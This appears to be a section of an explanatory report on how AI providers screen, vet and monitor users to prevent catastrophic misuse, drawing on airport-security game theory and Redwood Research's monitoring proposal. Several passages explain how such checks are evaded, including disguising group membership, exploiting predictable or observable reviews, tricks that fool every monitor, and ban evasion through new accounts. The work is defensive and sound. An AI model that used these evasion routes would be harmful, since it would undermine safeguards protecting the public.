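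*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better in the mathematical model than six placed uniformly at random. ARMOR's schedules also did better in laboratory games where volunteers played the attacker. The field evidence is much weaker. Seven checkpoint stops found guns in January 2009, but nobody knows how many guns got past. The airport had also increased its security budget, so a simple comparison with earlier years would be misleading. Taylor and colleagues add that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen.

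Researchers later extended the method from places to people. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, by Brown, Sinha and colleagues, proposed "threat screening games" because screening everyone equally can waste limited resources. In these games, the airport knows each passenger's risk category, and the attacker poses as a passenger and picks a time when detection is least likely (*AI for Social Impact*, 2020).

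### Why every group needs some checks

An AI provider faces the same problem when dangerous users can choose their group. With 1 million error-free reviews in the invented population, starting with the riskier group finds all 50 dangerous users in it if they stay, but none if they all leave. Checking 1% of every group finds one of the 100 dangerous users on average, whether or not they move.

The best plan for users who can move depends on the cost of a disguise. Let S be how much more a user values succeeding than being caught, and k the cost of moving to the other group. Moving is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of being caught by more than k ÷ S. The provider should therefore check the riskier group more often, but only up to this limit:

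largest useful gap between the groups' chances of a check = cost of a disguise ÷ value of success

If a disguise costs $20 and success is worth $200, the gap between the two groups' check rates is ten percentage points. The provider would check 10.9% of the riskier group and 0.9% of everyone else, and find about six dangerous users. If success is worth $200,000, the gap shrinks to 0.01 points, so the provider checks both groups at almost the same rate. A prior based on signals that are cheap to fake is therefore least useful against the most determined people. Random account reviews also can't be the main defence against them, since even the best plan finds only about 1% of them.

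The checks must also be hard to predict. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, note that three people can defeat a stadium that searches every nth visitor. One goes in and counts, and the other two swap places so that the person with the weapon isn't searched. Purely random checks miss some people, though. If an employer rechecks a random 10% of its staff each year, about 35% will have had no recheck after ten years. A provider with a verified tier could review every member within a set period and add random reviews, so that a member who has just been reviewed could be reviewed again at any time.

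Users should not be able to tell when a review has happened. Suppose a provider can review an account only once over two months, and its owner wants to misuse it once. If the owner sees the review happen in the first month, they can misuse the account in the second without being caught. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the best schedule. If the penalty for being caught equals the gain from misuse, the provider should review in the first month with a probability of one-third. The paper also shows that an inspector who commits to a random schedule can get the inspected party to act legally for as long as inspections remain. An AI provider has an advantage because it can read a conversation without the user noticing.

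### Proof that costs something to fake

A larger difference in treatment is justified when dangerous users find it harder to disguise themselves, which is the main argument for vetting organisations and requiring hardware keys. But even good vetting can lower the odds of danger less than its rejection rates suggest. Suppose it rejects 90% of dangerous applicants and 20% of innocent ones. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one-eighth. If dangerous people are also four times as likely to apply, because they want the access more, the odds that a vetted user is dangerous are still half those for users in general.

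Account theft limits how safe any trusted tier can be, and hardware keys help prevent it. Anthropic has given members of its lowest cyber tier until 15 December 2026 to adopt login methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys. Until then, their API keys expire every seven days. In the earlier takeover example, dangerous people controlled one verified account in 10,000 because they kept each stolen account for about five weeks. If every stolen login stopped working after seven days, they would control about one in 52,000.

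Neither measure says much about a legitimate owner's intentions, so a provider has to keep watching after it grants access.

### Redwood Research's proposal

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies heavily on such monitoring. Redwood wrote it when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current and users could easily trick models into giving dangerous answers, and asked how a company could prevent a catastrophe even if models never became harder to trick.

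For biology, the company would remove virology and related data from the main model's training. A separate service, costing perhaps five times as much, would offer a model trained on that data. Users would have to submit something like a passport, which makes it harder to hold several accounts and easier to prosecute misuse. Several different monitoring models would check each exchange, some seeing only part of it, so that a trick that gets past one may not get past the others. Human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges and some random ones. The company would permanently ban anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism and refer them to the FBI.

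The prior is used here mainly to control access, because users who pass the identity check are still monitored. That monitoring might still catch a dangerous user who is a credentialed scientist.

The proposal assumes that an attacker needs at least hundreds of answers. In its example, experts can read the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, and each harmful request has a 5% chance of being among them. If an attacker needs 100 answers, the chance of catching them before they finish is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. It falls to 40% if they need ten answers and 5% if they need one. Redwood Research acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough, but thinks they would probably not help much with bioterrorism.

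The calculation also treats each request as a separate chance of detection. If one attacker in ten has a trick that fools every monitor every time, at least 10% of attackers will escape however many requests they make. Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker, about one in 200 will get through by luck. The proposed response is to shut down the service or strengthen the monitoring if there are more than three open FBI investigations.

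Bans work only if the provider can link a person's accounts. At a 5% detection rate, an account survives for about 20 harmful requests on average, so someone who can keep opening new accounts will get 100 answers after about five bans. Even imperfect linking helps a great deal. If each detection had a 50% chance of exposing the person behind the account, only 8% of such people would get all 100 answers. But people in the same laboratory or household may share devices and payment cards, and temporarily banning close associates, as Redwood suggests the company consider, could punish them for someone else's conduct.

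The proposal is weaker for cybercrime. A company can't easily keep hacking knowledge out of a model that writes software, and it may not be able to require identification from everyone who uses its main service. Redwood argues that companies can tolerate more misuse for cybercrime because the main danger is cheaper labour for existing criminals. To keep the damage below $100 million, a company might only need to block misuse once it exceeds 100,000 requests. This argument doesn't cover a single exploit that shuts down a hospital network. The proposal also doesn't cover models that people can download and run themselves.

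### What innocent users pay

Most false flags would fall on security professionals and biologists, and a prior that treats their field as a risk makes this worse. Vetting also takes time, and Anthropic's goal of answering applications to its cyber programme within seven business days may be too slow for someone dealing with a security breach.

Providers reply that vetting restores access that blanket blocking would remove. Wybitul makes this argument, and the large rise in completed proof-of-concept exploits under Daybreak Blue supports it for users who pass vetting. The argument is weaker if having a verified tier makes a provider more willing to block everyone else.

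Some honest people can't be verified. A refugee may have papers that an identity service doesn't accept, and an independent researcher may have no employer to confirm their role. Wybitul lists unequal access among the scheme's unavoidable trade-offs, along with privacy and wrongful blocks. A provider can limit the unfairness by treating missing documents as no evidence either way and keeping the default safeguards for that user. Missing documents should count as a sign of danger only if there is evidence that dangerous users are more likely to lack them.

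Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Redwood suggests that companies tell people not to expect privacy when they use powerful models, just as they wouldn't expect it when emailing a contractor. That would be difficult for a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality. Stored conversations about unpatched flaws would also be valuable to thieves.

Appeals can undo many wrongful flags while clearing few dangerous users. Suppose a provider has flagged 100,000 innocent users and 46 dangerous ones. Sixty per cent of the innocent users appeal and 95% of those appeals succeed, while half of the dangerous users appeal and 20% of those appeals succeed. The provider then clears 57,000 innocent users and about five dangerous ones. It also learns which kinds of work its classifier gets wrong, though only from people who appeal. These results depend on reviewers asking for better evidence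 than the user's own explanation, such as confirmation from an employer. The provider can also keep its minimum restrictions on the most dangerous content after a successful appeal.

### How to test the whole system

To find out whether adding a prior helps, the provider has to compare the complete system with and without the prior, not just test the classifier alone. Both versions must flag the same number of innocent users. Otherwise, the prior may appear to help only because the system flags more people.

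Reporting only average recall isn't enough either. In the two-group example, the full prior catches 65% of dangerous users overall, but only 40% of those outside the riskier group. A dangerous user who can choose a group can therefore reduce their chance of being caught to 40%, so the provider should report recall for the type of account that is easiest to misuse. For those accounts, recall is 46% with a single threshold and 45% with the capped prior. The provider should also report the false-flag rate for the group whose innocent users are flagged most often, because an average can hide it.

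Both measures require planted test accounts with different histories. Testers could send the same harmful requests from new accounts, accounts with a year of clean history, purchased accounts and verified accounts. They would need about 1,500 accounts of each type to reliably distinguish a 46% detection rate from a 41% one, so the provider would probably have to automate much of the work.

Scripted tests can't measure how well people find new ways round the system, so a provider also needs a red team, a group of experts it pays to attack its safeguards. Under Redwood Research's standard, a system passes if the team has a very high chance of being caught when it makes about 50 varied bioterrorism requests. The team may first practise on a copy of the system built from open-weight models, and several teams should try.

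*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) adds conditions that make a pass more meaningful. The team should be more skilled than the novices it represents, have at least as many resources and as much information, and receive large payments for success. The developer should not train its safeguards on the team's requests, except to fix specific weaknesses, because the safeguards might then work only against that team.

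Experts also have to account for illegal methods that a red team can't use. The team can't steal a customer's account, for example, but the provider can give it a verified account with a long history of legitimate use and see how much help the team gets before anyone notices.
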